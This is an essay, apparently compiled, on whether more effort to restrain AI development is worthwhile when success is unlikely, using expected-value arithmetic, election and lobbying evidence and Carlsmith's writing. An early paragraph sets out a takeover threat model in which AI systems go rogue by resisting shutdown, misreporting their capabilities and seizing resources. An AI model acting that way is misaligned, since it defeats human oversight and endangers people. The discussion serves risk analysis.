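# The expected value of additional effort to restrain AI development when any single project will probably fail

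## What is capability restraint, and what question does marginal effort raise?

Capability restraint means deliberately slowing, limiting or halting the development of more capable AI so that safety work has time to keep up. It can be a company's own decision to wait, a national law, or an agreement between states. Most people who favour it worry mainly that somebody will build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, before anybody knows how to control it.

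The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this danger in a series of essays on the alignment problem, which is roughly the problem of getting powerful AI systems to act as their makers intend. In the first essay, he says that an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. It might resist being shut down, misreport what it can do, or gather resources without authorisation. Power is useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different aims could have a reason to do this. If enough of them do, and people fail to correct it, the rogue systems end up with most of the world's power, and humanity is pushed aside or killed. This could happen even if many systems go rogue separately, with no shared plan, and continue to fight or trade with one another. Misalignment risk is the probability that AI systems will kill or permanently disempower humanity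 while pursuing goals their makers did not intend.

The basic case for restraint is that it allows more time for safety work. In his March 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith points out that developers need to finish enough of this work at each stage to make the next stage survivable. AI systems may do most of it, since human researchers are scarce and slow, but how long the AIs have still matters. Opponents of restraint can deny that any realistic future requires the extra time. If they accept that some do, he says, their position for those futures amounts to "our plan is to die".

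This argument strongly supports a limited conclusion, that restraint would be very valuable in some possible futures. It leaves open how likely those futures are and whether anyone can achieve restraint. Carlsmith assumes that loss of control deserves to be taken seriously, and he answers only objections from people who agree. He notes that people also support restraint because of other concerns, such as bioweapons or mass unemployment, and guesses that these mostly strengthen the case. He is much less sure about the danger of a few people or governments gaining too much power, which some kinds of restraint could make worse.

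### Where restraint fits

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith 2025) uses a deliberately simple model. Every developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built or deployed, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Carlsmith names three "security factors" that help. Safety progress extends the range. Risk evaluation tracks the range and the frontier, and forecasts where the next step in development would move the frontier. Capability restraint holds development back whenever that step would move the frontier outside the range.

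He compares the situation to an expedition in a dark cave, where patches of slime release poison gas if anyone touches them. Safety progress is a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a weak flashlight that helps the party see it, and restraint is the party's ability to stand still until the lamp has melted the slime.

Capability restraint and technical safety work are complements, because each achieves little without the other. Technical safety work is the research and engineering meant to make AI systems safe, whether people or AI systems do it. The two compete only for people's time and donors' money.

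Several developers are advancing AI at once, each with its own capability frontier and its own range of capabilities it can handle safely. A careful developer gains little if a careless one causes a catastrophe. Fear of falling behind can also push all of them to take steps that none would take alone, so it matters a good deal who is restraining whom.

### One company, one country, several countries

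Company restraint means that a single developer chooses to slow down or stop. Carlsmith describes two versions. A company can "burn a lead", so if it is six months ahead of the next developer, it can spend up to six months on safety without falling behind. Or it can leave the race and accept that others will pass it. It might leave because it thinks the risk is too high, refuses to be the one that destroys humanity even if somebody else will, or hopes to ease the pressure on everyone else a little. It can still publish safety research after leaving.

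Company restraint is attractive because nobody else has to agree to it. But a company in the lead can slow down only until others catch up, and if a company drops out, the developers who continue still pose the danger.

Domestic restraint is restraint that a government imposes on AI developers in its own territory. It addresses competition between those developers because it binds them all, but it also involves coercion. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, treats voluntary action by companies as an easy choice and expects some government action to be necessary as well. He sees government action as different in character because it can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right. Carlsmith is more comfortable with the government's role here, because he thinks states exist partly to solve coordination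 problems that private actors won't solve themselves. Proposals range from modest reporting duties to the ban on superintelligence that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced in the United States in September 2026, which the newsletter *AI #185* took as a sign of how fast the politics was moving.

International restraint binds developers in several countries, either by agreement or by pressure from some states on others. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a cooperative approach, a treaty that halts dangerous advances until development can go ahead without catastrophic risk, while people keep the safe AI applications they already have. At the coercive extreme, one country or bloc would gain enough power to impose limits on the rest. Other approaches mix inducement and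 threat. For example, a coalition of democracies could block its rivals' access to advanced chips and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that comply. Carlsmith thinks the international case is the hardest, partly because no global body has the authority over the world that a government has over its own companies. He isn't sure that anyone should want such a body, even if it lowered misalignment risk.

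### Stopping, and approving the next step

Restraints also differ in whether and when they let development continue. *Safety standards*, a proposed framework for AI regulation, describes rules that a regulator can write to forbid a developer from taking some step until a condition is met. The step might be training another model with more than ten times the computing power, or giving a system the ability to write to the internet. The condition might be that some months have passed, or that the developer has produced a safety argument the regulator finds sufficient; if there is no condition, the rule is a ban.

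Carlsmith calls stopping "red-lighting" and approval "green-lighting". A regime that only red-lights is simpler to write and explain. Someone very pessimistic about alignment research, or afraid that it will lead to more capable systems, may see no point in planning for approval yet. Others, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of a halt, hope to use the time to raise human intelligence enough to solve the alignment problem.

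Carlsmith prefers a regime that can do both. He doubts that states could maintain a pure ban for decades, so he wants the pause to include the alignment research that will be needed when it ends. He also thinks governments are less likely to adopt a regime that shows no way forward. He pictures a standing check that applies at every new level of capability, rather than one pause after which the race resumes. He concedes that approval might be too complicated to attempt at first, and that a pure halt could still be worth having if the danger were extreme enough.

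Many proposals fall somewhere between the two. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written by a group that forecasts AI progress, lays out four options for domestic restraint in rough order of difficulty:

- The government mandates a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally.
- Companies must devote most of their computing power (70%, say) to serving outside customers and a further share (say 25%) to safety research whose results they publish, which leaves little for building stronger models.
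- Companies may use AI to speed up their AI research only if the AI finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- Outside assessors estimate the risk each company is running, and the company must stay below a legal maximum.

The group considers the risk limit ideal because it lets development continue where the safety case is strong and restrains it where it is dangerous. But the risk limit also depends more than the other options on competent assessors and an honest government. The group would use the crude pause as a stopgap because it depends on them much less.

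Restraint can also apply to some capabilities and not others. Forethought, a research organisation, has published an argument that international projects should concentrate on limiting the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to automate AI research, and should encourage the most helpful ones. Katja Grace's earlier essay for AI Impacts, *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, likewise counts moving effort from riskier to less risky work as a way of slowing down.

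A two-year national pause and a permanent worldwide ban have different chances of happening and would do different amounts of good. Anyone who claims that restraint will work, or that it is hopeless, needs to say which kind they mean.

### The next unit of effort

Suppose a village choir is applying for two grants. It has a 90% chance of getting £2,000 from the local council and a 5% chance of getting £20,000 from a national foundation. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so the council application is worth £1,800 and the foundation application £1,000. The treasurer has one free evening, enough to improve one application. Her work would either raise the chance of the council grant from 90% to 95%, adding £100 in expected value, or raise the chance of the foundation grant from 5% to 7%, adding £400. She should therefore work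 on the foundation application, even though it will almost certainly fail.

Her evening is marginal effort, meaning the next unit of money or working time added to what people are already spending. Knowing the overall probability of success helped her very little in deciding where to spend it. She needed to know how much the extra evening would change that probability and how much success would be worth.

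Carlsmith puts the question about restraint in the same terms. He has just been discussing the commonest reason that people worried about AI give for staying away from it, which is that it will never work. He agrees that any given effort may well fail and that the resources might have done more good elsewhere. But that is true of almost anything worth attempting, and what matters, he says, is "the expected value of marginal effort, not the overall probability of success". A footnote to the essay names three quantities that a person would have to estimate:

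- how far they can move the probability by working on the issue;
- what it is worth to move it;
- how that compares with the expected value of the same effort somewhere else, for instance in technical safety work.

The first two together determine the value of the effort, and the last is what is given up to make it. The value can be negative, because work on restraint can leave the world worse off than doing no work at all.

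The footnote raises a problem for both sceptics and advocates of restraint. Sceptics who say "this is unlikely to work" have left out most of the comparison. Advocates who agree that restraint is very unlikely but call it humanity's best remaining shot have left it out too, because "best" is a claim about the alternatives and needs its own defence. Carlsmith thinks many forms of restraint, including some of the most ambitious, are plausible enough and valuable enough to deserve serious effort, though not all of the effort. He presents this as his current sense and gives no figures.

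Carlsmith works at Anthropic, one of the companies that restraint would bind, and says in the essay that he speaks only for himself. When he announced his move there in November 2025, he said that the company would have to approve what he wrote about his own work there, but that he could otherwise write freely about AI if he made clear that he wasn't speaking for Anthropic. He admitted that social pressure and money could still affect what he says. It seems fair to discount somewhat his view that technical safety work deserves continued investment, because that view is easy to hold inside an AI company. His support for making it illegal to proceed without a neutral party's certificate of safety is harder to hold there, and the three quantities are the right ones regardless of who lists them.

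His career move also illustrates the allocation problem. He thought restraint was extremely important, but he still took a job helping to design the intended character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He judged that his background suited him unusually well to that work, that not everyone should work on restraint, and that people inside companies can sometimes support restraint by sharing evidence of danger or backing regulation. He was unsure he had chosen correctly, and much of his doubt was about what else he could have been doing.

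People have different alternatives, so they can agree on every fact about AI and still reach different answers. A donor can move money from a laboratory to a campaign in an afternoon. A machine learning researcher who turns to lobbying gives up the use of years of training and the safety research she would have done. For a campaigner who couldn't do that research, the realistic alternative may be campaigning on another issue. An official drafting a bill may be able to raise the chance of successful restraint more in a month than most donors could in a year, but couldn't use that month to produce a technical result in alignment research.

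## Why does a low chance of success not settle whether to work on something?

The three quantities in Carlsmith's footnote fit into one line of arithmetic once harm has a term of its own:

value of a unit of effort = (change in probability × value of success) − expected harm − what the same effort would have achieved elsewhere

This calculation does not include the overall chance of success. That chance can still be evidence about one of the terms, and most of the serious disagreement is about that term.

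The change in probability is the chance of success if somebody makes the effort minus the chance if nobody does. It includes the effects of other people's reactions. If a donor gives $10 million to a campaign and another donor withdraws $4 million because the campaign now looks well funded, the gift pays for only $6 million of extra campaigning. If the gift instead attracts other donors, it adds more than $10 million.

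The value of success is how much better the world would be if the project succeeded than if it failed. For restraint, a convenient measure is how many percentage points success would take off the risk of catastrophe, minus the downsides of success, such as a medical cure arriving later. Success also comes in degrees. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic in absolute terms even about domestic regulation, but he thinks limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference. A fuller calculation would therefore treat a weak law, a strong law and a treaty separately, multiply the change in each one's probability by its value, and add up the results.

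Expected harm is the chance that the work makes things worse, multiplied by how much worse. Even a failed campaign can do harm, for example if it is clumsy and hardens the opposition. The good the effort would have done elsewhere must be measured in the same unit as the other terms, after subtracting any harm it would have done there. A positive total means the effort does more good here than in the best alternative. The effort may still do some good if the total is negative, but less than it could have done elsewhere.

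### Two invented projects

In a hypothetical example, a donor has $10 million to give to one of two projects, each of which would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe if it succeeded. The money would raise Project A's chance of success from 2% to 2.1%, and success would lower the risk by 30 percentage points. The same money would raise Project B's chance from 60% to 60.2%, and success would lower the risk by 5 percentage points.

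| | Chance before | Chance after $10 million | Risk removed by success | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 2% | 2.1% | 30 pp | 0.03 pp |
| Project B | 60% | 60.2% | 5 pp | 0.01 pp |
| Project A, if the money does less | 2% | 2.01% | 30 pp | 0.003 pp |

On the donor's original estimates, A is three times as good a use of the money as B. If B is the best alternative, the formula gives A a net value of 0.02 pp before subtracting any harm, and an expected harm of 0.02 pp would reduce that to zero.

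B feels like the safe choice, but it isn't very safe for the donor. The $10 million turns failure into success in one case out of 500 for B and one out of 1,000 for A. In all the other cases B would have succeeded or failed without the money. A high overall chance of success is a different thing from a high chance of having mattered. (How far anyone should act on chances this small is a further question.)

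If the donor was too hopeful about A, and the money raises its chance by only 0.01 pp, the gain falls to 0.003 pp, less than a third of B's. The two projects tie when the money raises A's chance by about 0.033 pp. The ranking therefore depends on whether $10 million raises A's chance by a tenth of a percentage point or a hundredth, not on A's starting chance, which is 2% in both versions. It is hard to think of a poll or a track record that could show which increase is right.

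### Thresholds and deciding votes

How much extra effort changes the probability of success depends a great deal on when it arrives. Some projects have S-shaped returns, where early effort achieves little, each addition then achieves more than the one before, and later gains shrink as the good opportunities run out. A campaign for a new law, for example, may need a draft bill, a sponsor and a coalition before it is worth seeking any legislator's vote.

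Other projects have a sharp threshold, and voting is the clearest example. One more vote changes the result of a two-candidate election only when the other votes are tied or very nearly tied. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimates that, shortly before the 2008 American presidential election, the average voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding it. The chance was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado.

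Many philosophers have concluded that voting to change the outcome is irrational. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, argues that they are wrong, because a better government can benefit a whole population enough to outweigh the low odds that one vote decides the election. A published reply, *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, disputes one of his premises but agrees that many philosophers dismissed the idea too hastily.

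*Casting the Decisive Vote* (Ord 2023) derives a minimum for the chance that one vote decides a simple majority election. The minimum depends only on the number of other voters (n) and the underdog's chance of winning (p). Ord assumes that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak, so on at least one side of the 50% mark, the probabilities never fall as the results get closer to a tie. That side has about n/2 possible results, with a combined probability of at least p. An exact tie is at least as likely as the average of these results, so its probability is at least p ÷ (n/2).

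If two candidates have even chances, one vote among n has at least a 1/n chance of deciding the election. That minimum falls to 1/(5n) if the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, and to 1/(50n) at 1%. Suppose there are a million voters, and the better candidate has a 10% chance of winning and would be worth $100 to each voter. A vote then has at least a 1 in 5 million chance of securing a $100 million benefit, so it is worth at least $20. If the candidate's chance is 1%, the minimum falls to $2, which could still justify a short walk to the polling station.

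Ord also warns that in an election with two levels, casting the deciding vote at the lower level may not affect the final result. If one voter breaks a tie in California, the rest of the country has probably swung heavily to the Republicans, so California's electoral votes no longer matter. Similarly, winning over the deciding member of a committee is worth little if bills that barely pass committee nearly always fail on the floor.

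### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

An election has a known threshold, but nobody knows how much campaigning it would take for a government to restrain AI developers, perhaps not even to within a factor of ten. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Global Priorities Project, 2014) offers a simple model for such cases. It mainly concerns research questions but gives political lobbying as another possible example.

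He supposes that a problem has some difficulty D. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves the problem completely. Somebody who can't even guess the order of magnitude of D has little reason to think it more likely to lie between $10 million and $20 million than between $100 million and $200 million. The corresponding prior (the probabilities a person starts with) is log-uniform, which means that every doubling of D between a lower limit x and an upper limit y is equally likely. The chance that D is no more than some amount z is then the share of the doublings between x and y that z has already covered:

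chance of success by the time total spending reaches z = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The slope of this curve at z is the chance that the next unit of spending is the one that succeeds:

chance from the next unit = 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x))

Only z, the effort already spent, changes as spending grows, so the chance that an extra dollar brings success is proportional to 1/z. This is because every doubling of spending has the same chance of success, but doubling from $10 million costs $10 million and doubling from $100 million costs $100 million. Each dollar of the later doubling therefore adds a tenth as much chance of success.

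Suppose the total spending needed to succeed, D, is between $1 million and $1,024 million. That range contains ten doublings, each with a 10% chance of containing D. The million spent after the first $10 million has about a 1.4% chance of being the one that succeeds, and the million spent after the first $100 million has about a 0.14% chance.

These chances are estimated before any money is spent. If campaigners have already spent z and failed, D must be greater than z, and the remaining possibilities become more likely. Cotton-Barratt adjusts the formula to 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/z)). The next million then has a chance of about 2.2% after $10 million and 0.43% after $100 million, a fivefold drop instead of a tenfold one. The 1/z rule is therefore only approximate, and works best while spending is far below the upper limit. Close to the limit, the adjusted chance rises, but only because the model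 has an artificial, abrupt cutoff there. Cotton-Barratt also tries a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit and a long tail of very hard cases, and finds that the chance is a constant divided by z.

The model represents a state of ignorance, so anyone who knows something about the problem should depart from it. When COVID appeared, nobody had yet spent anything on a vaccine for it. A commenter on Kwa (2022), *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, points out that raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would still have had no appreciable effect, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have done a lot. A problem may also be impossible to solve. When a reader raised this possibility, Cotton-Barratt replied that the value of working on a problem is the value it would have if a solution certainly existed, multiplied by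 the probability that one exists.

Restraint has a deadline, since a law that passes after somebody has built the dangerous system is worth little. In *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, finm (2024) calculates what extra effort adds when a problem has to be solved in time. If the difficulty could lie anywhere from x to y, everybody else will spend s before the deadline, and a donor adds e, the chance of success rises by ln((s + e)/s) ÷ ln(y/x). For example, adding $10 million to other people's $100 million raises the chance of success by about 1.4 percentage points if the difficulty could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range, and by about 0.7 points if the range is a millionfold.

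A donor who ignored this uncertainty could misjudge her gift. If she were sure that success would take $105 million, she would credit the gift with the whole victory, but if she were sure it would take $200 million, she would think the gift useless. Instead, finm recommends "moderate fatalism", in which people expect not to make the difference but do the work anyway if their small contribution to the odds is worth it.

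### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses a well-known method for splitting up the value of extra effort. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the good done by an extra dollar is the product of three factors, which Kwa writes out as follows:

- importance, the good done for each 1% of the problem solved;
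- tractability, the percentage of the problem solved for each 1% increase in resources;
- neglectedness, the percentage increase in resources that an extra dollar represents.

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per dollar, because the intermediate units cancel. 80,000 Hours treats a 10% chance of solving a whole problem as equal to solving 10% of it for certain. So for a project that either succeeds or fails, tractability times neglectedness is the change in the probability of success per dollar, and importance is the value of success. These factors leave out the harm a project might do and the alternatives to it, so anyone using them has to account for those separately.

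For example, suppose Project A already has $100 million and Project B has $1 billion. The donor's $10 million would increase A's funding by 10% and B's by 1%. Each 1% increase raises A's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points and B's by 0.2, so B is twenty times as tractable. But B is only a tenth as neglected and a sixth as important, so donating to A has three times the expected value.

People who dismiss restraint with "it will never work" usually confuse its overall chance of success with its tractability. The phrase can mean that restraint will fail on its present course, or that it would fail however hard anyone tried. Only a very strong version of the second claim settles whether to work on it. Cotton-Barratt (2014) shows why in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, which models tractability as p ÷ ln(y/z), where z is the spending so far and p is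 the chance that the problem is solved by the time spending reaches some much larger amount y. If campaigners could spend a hundred times as much and still have almost no chance of success, p is close to zero and so is tractability. Perpetual motion machines are like this. He adds a correction for problems that are solvable in principle but not yet feasible, such as sending people to other stars.

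Short of those extremes, a low chance of success reduces the expected value of extra work but doesn't bring it to zero. Cotton-Barratt applies the model to nuclear fusion, assuming annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion if fusion works, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent a hundred times as much as it has so far. On these assumptions, each extra dollar is worth about $22. If the chance of success were 5% and nothing else changed, an extra dollar would still be worth about $2.20.

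Kwa argues that tractability varies less than people assume. His baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved if resources double. If every doubling is equally useful, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10%. Few problems that people seriously consider are that hard to solve. He allows exceptions for problems that have no solution, that nobody has a plan for attacking, or for which the next doubling happens to be unusually useless. A sceptic who thinks that nobody has a workable way to verify a treaty on AI is claiming that restraint is one of these exceptions. That is a much better objection than saying the chance of success is low, because other people can check it.

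### When a low chance is a bad sign

Sceptics still have a strong point, because people usually have reasons for a figure like 2%. They may think that the industry is too powerful or that governments don't trust one another, and such obstacles also limit what the next $10 million can do. In Ord's election, a voter's minimum chance of deciding the result is proportional to the underdog's chance of winning. For most causes that look hopeless, it's reasonable to start by assuming that extra effort will change the odds very little.

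Past spending provides a rough check on claims about how much more effort would help. If past effort has only helped, it can't have raised the chance of success by more than the present chance. Project A's supporters have spent $100 million and its chance of success is 2%, so each $10 million has added at most 0.2 percentage points on average. The donor's hope of adding another 0.1 points is therefore believable. If they had spent $2 billion to reach the same 2%, the average would be at most 0.01 points per $10 million, the figure that put A behind B.

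A 2% chance of success after decades of expensive failure is much less promising than a 2% chance that hardly anyone has tried to improve. Past returns can be a misleading guide if circumstances change. Carlsmith thinks political will could shift dramatically as AI begins to transform the world, so the next $10 million might achieve far more than the last. But anyone who expects returns well above the historical average should be able to explain what has changed.

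A worse problem is that people can choose inputs that give the answer they want. Ord describes an example from the study of elections. Political scientists often use a model in which every voter independently backs a candidate with the same fixed probability. One scholar set that probability at exactly 50% and found that a vote's chance of being decisive was roughly 1 in the square root of the number of voters. Another chose a value like 50.5%, for an electorate the size of America's in 2004, and got something like 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹. The tiny figure was plainly wrong, since in 1985 a single vote decided control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had nearly 2.5 million voters. Election researchers can correct such mistakes with polls and past results, but campaigners for AI restraint have no comparable evidence.

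Multiplying the average value of success by the average chance of success can give a badly wrong estimate of what an attempt is worth. finm imagines a box holding one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin toss. One pays $1,000 but is almost impossible to solve in an hour, while the other is trivial and pays $1. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of solving the puzzle is about one half, so multiplying them suggests that an hour's attempt is worth $250. It is worth less than $1, because the $1,000 comes only with the puzzle that is almost impossible to solve. Efforts to restrain AI may well vary in the same way. A lasting worldwide halt might remove the most risk but be nearly impossible to bring about, while a modest reporting rule would be easy to pass and remove very little risk. Multiplying the value of the halt by how much extra effort raises the chance of passing the rule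 would overstate the value of working on either.

A similar error is to count all of AI risk when estimating importance, but only the budgets of a few campaign groups when estimating neglectedness. 80,000 Hours warns users to define the problem the same way for both.

### A calculation about pausing AI

One published calculation, aimed at critics of the PauseAI movement, concludes that pausing AI has positive expected value. It compares a future in which superintelligence arrives by 2034 with one in which people delay it until 2100. It assumes that AI has a 50% chance of going right in the early case and 70% in the late one, because safety researchers get decades more to work. Relative to a future in which AI never surpasses human intelligence, a good outcome is worth $10²⁶, about a trillion times the world's present output, and a bad one costs $10¹⁸. Waiting until 2100 costs $10²⁴ in deaths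 and suffering that AI could have prevented.

With these inputs, arrival by 2034 is worth about $5 × 10²⁵ and arrival in 2100 about $6.9 × 10²⁵. The delay reduces the value of a good outcome by only 1%, so the pause has the higher expected value if it raises the chance of that outcome by a little more than half a percentage point. The author doubts that any reasonable choice of numbers would reverse the result. One commenter disagreed, arguing that civilisation might collapse without superintelligence and that a future run by misaligned AI might have considerable value. The argument is strong for readers who share the author's values and believe that extra time would help safety research at all.

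But it only estimates the value of success. It compares a world that pauses with one that doesn't, without considering how anyone would bring the pause about, and finds a difference of about $1.9 × 10²⁵. If the formula uses that figure as the value of success, a $10 million campaign would be worth $19 million even if it raised the chance of a pause by only one in a billion billion. No evidence could support or refute a probability that small, so almost any campaign would pass the test.

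Almost any competing project would pass this test too. On these figures, a technical safety project that raised the chance of a good outcome by the same one in a billion billion would be worth $100 million. The enormous value of a good outcome is the same for both projects, so it cancels out when a donor compares them. The comparison then depends on the 20 percentage points that the pause would add to the chance of a good outcome, and on how much each project would change the odds of achieving its own aim.

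Suppose a donor accepts that a pause would reduce risk by 20 pp, and her best alternative, like Project B, removes 0.01 pp of risk for $10 million. To match it, a $10 million campaign must raise the chance of a pause by 0.05 pp, or one in 2,000. A campaigner would have to make that figure believable to her by saying which officials or voters the campaign would reach and what they would then do differently.

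## When does it make sense to fund many projects that will each probably fail?

A campaign that raises the chance of a pause by one in 2,000 will almost certainly make no difference to whether a pause happens. Funding twenty long shots instead of one can improve the odds that at least one succeeds, but how much depends on why the projects fail, and especially on whether they tend to fail together.

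### When one success is enough

Suppose that twenty projects each have a 5% chance of success, that only one needs to succeed, and that they fail for unrelated reasons. The chance that all twenty fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so there is a 64% chance of at least one success. A twenty-first project adds 1.8 percentage points rather than 5, because another project will usually have succeeded already.

Now suppose that all twenty projects need the same political opening, such as a wave of public alarm after an AI accident, and that this opening has a 10% chance of occurring. If it occurs, each project has a 50% chance of success; otherwise they all fail. Each project still has a 5% chance overall, so a funder who assessed them one at a time would notice no difference, but the chance that at least one succeeds can't exceed 10%.

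| Projects funded | Chance of at least one success, unrelated failures | Chance of at least one success, shared opening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 64.2% | just under 10% |

With a shared opening, the twenty-first project adds about one in 20 million.

An extra project changes the result only if it succeeds and all the others fail. A funder with twenty projects waiting for the same opening would therefore do better to add one that doesn't need it. If the opening has a 10% chance of occurring, an independent project with only a 2% chance of success would add 1.8 percentage points to the chance that at least one project succeeds. The funder could also try to make the opening more likely. Raising its chance from 10% to 12% adds two points if twenty projects are ready to use it, but only one point if a single project is.

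All this assumes that successes after the first add nothing. If each of the twenty laws would instead add the same amount of good, a funder who wants to do the most good on average can ignore the correlation. The expected number of successes is one (20 × 5%) with or without the shared opening. The shared opening only changes the spread of outcomes, giving a 10% chance of about ten laws and a 90% chance of none.

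### When several things must all go right

Some projects are parts of a larger project that fails if any part fails. If four necessary parts each have an independent 50% chance of success, the larger project has a 6.25% chance. Raising one part's chance to 60% raises the overall chance to 7.5%, a gain of 1.25 points. Raising all four to 60% raises the overall chance to about 13%, a gain more than four times as large.

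The weakest part usually deserves attention first. If four parts must all succeed, and three have a 90% chance while the fourth has 10%, the overall chance is 7.3%. Adding ten points to the weak part doubles the overall chance to 14.6%, a gain nine times as large as adding ten points to a strong part, which raises it only to 8.1%. But the weak part may be weak because nobody knows how to improve it, and ten points there could then cost far more than nine times as much.

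Correlation helps when every part must succeed, although it hurts a funder who needs only one success out of many. If two of the four parts, each with a 50% chance of success, always succeed or fail together, the chance that all four succeed doubles from 6.25% to 12.5%.

Bills in different American states come closest to independent projects, because each has its own sponsor, legislature and governor. They aren't fully independent, since the same companies may oppose all of them and Congress could override them all. Their benefits also overlap, because a state's law adds little if a similar law in a large state already binds a developer everywhere it operates.

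Campaigns that prepare for a crisis are much more alike than they look. One group may be drafting a bill, another training spokespeople and a third building a list of volunteers, but all three could be waiting for the same accident. A tenth group preparing for that accident may add almost nothing, even though having one ready is worth a lot.

An international agreement needs both a way to verify that other countries are complying and governments that want to sign. Money for verification research is wasted if the governments never want an agreement, and diplomacy may fail if they want one but can't verify compliance. A single frightening event could make several governments willing at the same time, and this correlation helps because an agreement needs several governments to be willing at once.

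### What happens to most lobbying campaigns

The best evidence on how often such efforts succeed comes from American lobbying in general. For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) took a random sample of lobbying organisations from disclosure reports, weighted towards the most active, to avoid the famous cases that dominate writing about influence. They asked a lobbyist at each organisation which federal issue they had most recently dealt with. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to Medicaid's pay rates for social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

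After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues. After four years, it had not changed on 58, had changed modestly on 13, and had changed significantly on 27. So policy stayed the same on most issues, but when it changed, the change was usually large. In one case, the Environmental Protection Agency cut the permitted sulphur in petrol by 90%, after years in which refiners could safely assume the limit would stay the same.

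A Progressive Policy Institute commentary calls 40% an astonishing success rate for Washington. But that figure is a share of issues rather than campaigns, and an issue counts as changed even if one of the groups seeking change lost. Some of the changes were also major presidential initiatives that might have passed with little outside help. So 27 in 98 is a poor estimate of the chance that a campaign for AI restraint will succeed, and an even worse estimate of the chance that its donors will be responsible.

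The study is more useful as evidence that campaigns depend on the same political opportunities. When the president's administration pushed for change, significant change followed within four years on 8 of 12 issues. When it defended existing policy, significant change followed on only 3 of 18. Lobbyists planned around this. Baumgartner and colleagues found few of them working on tax cuts in the last year of the Clinton administration, but business groups proposed many once George W. Bush took office. Twenty federal campaigns that all need a friendly president are closer to the table's 10% column than to its 64% column.

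Opportunities to change policy can also disappear. A proposal to abolish a 3% tax on telephone bills had the support of nearly 100 groups and no organised opposition, but it failed after the economy weakened and Congress lost interest in tax cuts outside the president's own plans. Advocates of hearing tests for newborns spent a decade making much the same argument before Congress paid for a small programme of state grants. On 62 of the 98 issues, lobbying began before the first two-year period and continued after it. Someone who funds AI restraint for only two years should therefore expect to miss most of the available success.

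### What extra money buys

Money made little difference to who won. On issues where the study could compare the sides, the side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted 52% of the time. Money mattered somewhat more in a statistical model that also accounted for the president's position and other obstacles. In that model, moving a side that wanted change from the 20th to the 80th percentile of resources, relative to its opponents, raised its estimated chance of at least modest success within two years from 17% to 32%. After four years, there was no significant relationship between resources and success.

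A donor can't use these figures to predict what her money would do, because groups choose where to spend based partly on their chances and their rivals. Large resources on one side tended to bring out large resources on the other, and the contest was very lopsided on only 19 of the 98 issues. A donation to groups trying to restrain AI development could likewise prompt AI companies to spend more against them.

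Economists have since tried to isolate the effect of the spending itself. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2016) studied all federal energy legislation in the 2007–2008 Congress, using a model in which firms choose how much to spend to change a policy's chance of enactment. The effect was statistically significant but very small. In Kang's presentation of the research, *Lobbying for Power*, lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment by 0.05 percentage points on average, partly because competing interests cancelled each other out. The average return on the money was still over 130%.

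Both results can be true because the stakes were large. A shift of 0.05 percentage points is one chance in 2,000, which is worth $500,000 to a firm that stands to gain $1 billion. Firms could therefore rationally pay for lobbying that almost never decided anything. Kang (2015) adds that lobbying might also keep some policies off the agenda, an effect that wouldn't show up in data on introduced bills.

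Lobbying had a much larger effect on one bill. The economist Ashwin Rode and a co-author studied the Waxman-Markey bill of 2009–10, which would have created a national system of tradable carbon permits. They used prediction-market prices to estimate how much each firm stood to gain or lose, and compared those estimates with its lobbying spending. They put the average return on lobbying at more than 400% and found that lobbying cut the bill's chance of passing by up to 12 percentage points. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports a similar fall, from 55% to 42%, and says that returns diminished as spending rose.

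It also reports that firms expecting to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than firms expecting to gain. This is discouraging for AI restraint because the developers it would bind are likely to be the ones expecting to lose. But the finding also means that spending on lobbying can change a major bill's chance of passing by several percentage points. The returns in both studies are profits to firms, so they show that small changes in probability can repay their cost, but not that a charitable donor would do equally well.

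### Judging the portfolio and the organisation

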